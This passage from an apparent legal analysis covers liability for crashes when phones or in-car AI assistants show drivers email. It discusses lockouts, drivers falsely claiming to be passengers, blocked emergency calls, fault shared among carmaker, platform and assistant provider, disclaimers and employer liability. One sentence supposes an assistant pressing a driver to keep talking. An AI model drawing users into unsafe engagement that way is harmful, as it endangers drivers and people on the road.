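| The product had no lockout | The driver | The driver's insurer, which may try to recover from the maker | Fairly certain for phones, much less so for a car's own screen |
| A sensor missed the driver | The driver | The driver's insurer, which may try to recover from the maker | Fairly certain, unless the maker knew of the fault |
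| The driver falsely claimed to be a passenger | The driver | The driver's insurer | Very likely, but the maker may share the cost if it ignored contrary evidence |
| The lock blocked an urgent call | The maker, if it blocked an emergency number and the delay caused harm | The same | Uncertain, because the effect of the delay is hard to prove |

If a car has no lockout, its maker has a weaker defense than Apple had. The carmaker controls what the dashboard shows in Drive, and the car already detects which gear it is in, so a lock on email text would cost very little to add. A plaintiff could also cite NHTSA's guidelines, which recommend locking such text, as evidence that a reasonable carmaker would have added the lock. That argument would be weaker for spoken emails, which the guidelines don't cover and which may keep some drivers from picking up a phone.

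When a lockout fails to detect a driver, people are usually as safe as they would have been without it, and the driver knew they were driving. Both facts weigh against holding the maker liable, but US law makes an exception when a company undertakes to protect people and someone relies on it. For example, a parent might let a teenager take the car only because an app promised to block the phone. If the app then fails because its maker was careless, the maker could be liable to the people the teenager hits. One error by a detector that is right 97% of the time doesn't prove a defect. The evidence would be much stronger if the detector missed every driver in a particular model of car and the company had known about the fault for months.

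A jury will have little sympathy for a driver who lies to the device. But after Passenger Play, a maker can't easily argue that such lies are unforeseeable. Suppose the driver says "I'm a passenger", and the car shows the email even though its sensor registers an empty passenger seat. If a crash follows, an injured person could argue that using the sensor to block the email would have been safer and needed no new hardware. A jury might well assign the carmaker a share of the fault.

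A lockout can also cause harm by blocking an urgent call. If a driver has a heart attack and the lockout stops a passenger's phone from calling an ambulance, the maker can't claim that nobody could have expected an emergency in a car. California and Illinois both exempt emergency calls from their phone bans. The family would still have to prove that an earlier ambulance would have made a difference, which is often hard. If the lockout only delays a call to a client, almost certainly nobody will have to pay damages. Makers can avoid most of this risk by never locking emergency numbers.

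### Carmaker, phone platform or assistant provider?

Three companies may be involved when an assistant shows a driver an email. With ChatGPT in CarPlay, for example, the carmaker supplies the screen, Apple controls the layout and decides which apps may appear, and OpenAI controls what the assistant says. In the United States, each company would generally be responsible for its own design. Apple would be the natural defendant if its template showed too much text, and OpenAI if the assistant pressed the driver to keep talking.

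The split matters most when the driver has little money. Suppose a pedestrian's losses total $1 million, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the driver, 20% to the carmaker and 10% to the assistant provider. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the companies owe $300,000 between them. If the driver has $25,000 of insurance and no savings, the pedestrian collects $325,000 and the rest goes unpaid.

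Under the EU directive, the pedestrian could claim the full amount from any company whose defective product caused the injury, even though the driver was also at fault. That company could then try to recover part of the money from the others. But if the injured person is the careless driver, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

A carmaker that builds an assistant into its cars is also responsible for it under the directive. The directive gives voice control as an example of a digital service that can count as part of a product. If the owner later installs a chatbot without the carmaker's involvement, the claim would more naturally be against the chatbot's provider. The companies can agree by contract who pays, but that doesn't limit what an injured pedestrian can claim.

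### What disclaimers are worth

Terms that leave safety up to the user, like those of OpenAI and Meta, can help a company defend against claims by its own users. A driver who ignored a clear warning will probably get less compensation, or none.

Warnings and terms of use protect a company much less against claims by people other than the user. A pedestrian never agreed to the terms, and a warning can even help the pedestrian's case. Snap showed people a message asking them not to "Snap and drive". In *Maynard*, the plaintiffs used that warning as part of their evidence that Snap could foresee the danger, and Colvin accepted it as relevant.

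A warning also protects a company less if the company's advertising contradicts it. A plaintiff's lawyer could show a jury the advice not to use an assistant in a moving car alongside a promotion for using it on the road.

The EU directive doesn't let companies exclude liability by contract. Its introductory text adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

### When the driver is at work

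An employer is generally liable for the negligence of employees who are doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver causes a crash while answering a customer's email through an assistant, the injured person will probably sue the delivery company. Claims of this kind are much better established than claims against the assistant's maker.

Commuting usually doesn't count as work, but this is less clear when people work on the way. If an employee has an assistant go through work emails on the drive to or from work, a lawyer could argue that the workday had already begun or hadn't ended. That argument is easier to make if the employer expects quick replies at all hours.

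Employers can also be at fault themselves, for instance if they know that staff text at the wheel and do nothing. They can require a lockout on work phones and vans, and a company that had one available but left it off would have trouble justifying that. A written ban on using phones in the car protects an employer less if managers keep messaging people they know are driving.

### Does adding a lockout increase the risk of being sued?

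The cases give companies some reassurance that adding a lockout doesn't amount to admitting that their earlier products were unsafe. Apple's patent didn't create a duty to use the technology. The Modisettes also wanted to rely on the driving mode Apple announced in 2017, but the judges considered it irrelevant to a phone released three years earlier.

US evidence rules also prevent a plaintiff, with some exceptions, from using a later safety improvement to prove that the older version was defective, because otherwise companies would hesitate to make improvements. A few weeks after a 2018 crash killed Barrett Riley, Tesla introduced a mode that lets owners cap a car's top speed with a PIN, and dedicated it to his memory. Electrek reports that Tesla later settled a related lawsuit on undisclosed terms. Under the EU directive, too, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

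Omitting a lockout may become riskier over time. As more companies lock text and video reliably, it gets harder for the others to argue that a lock is impractical. Being able to update software after release adds to the risk. In *Maynard*, Colvin noted that Snap might have released new versions of the app after learning how people used the filter, which would have given it further chances to fix the design. Makers of AI assistants update them constantly, so they have many such chances. Under the EU directive, a company that still controls its software can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep it safe.

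A working lockout on text and video probably lowers a maker's legal exposure, since it prevents some of the crashes that lead to lawsuits and gives the company evidence that it took care. But if a company advertises a lock as dependable and it often fails, the company's exposure could rise, because parents and employers may rely on the promise. Publishing the lock's error rates would reduce that risk.
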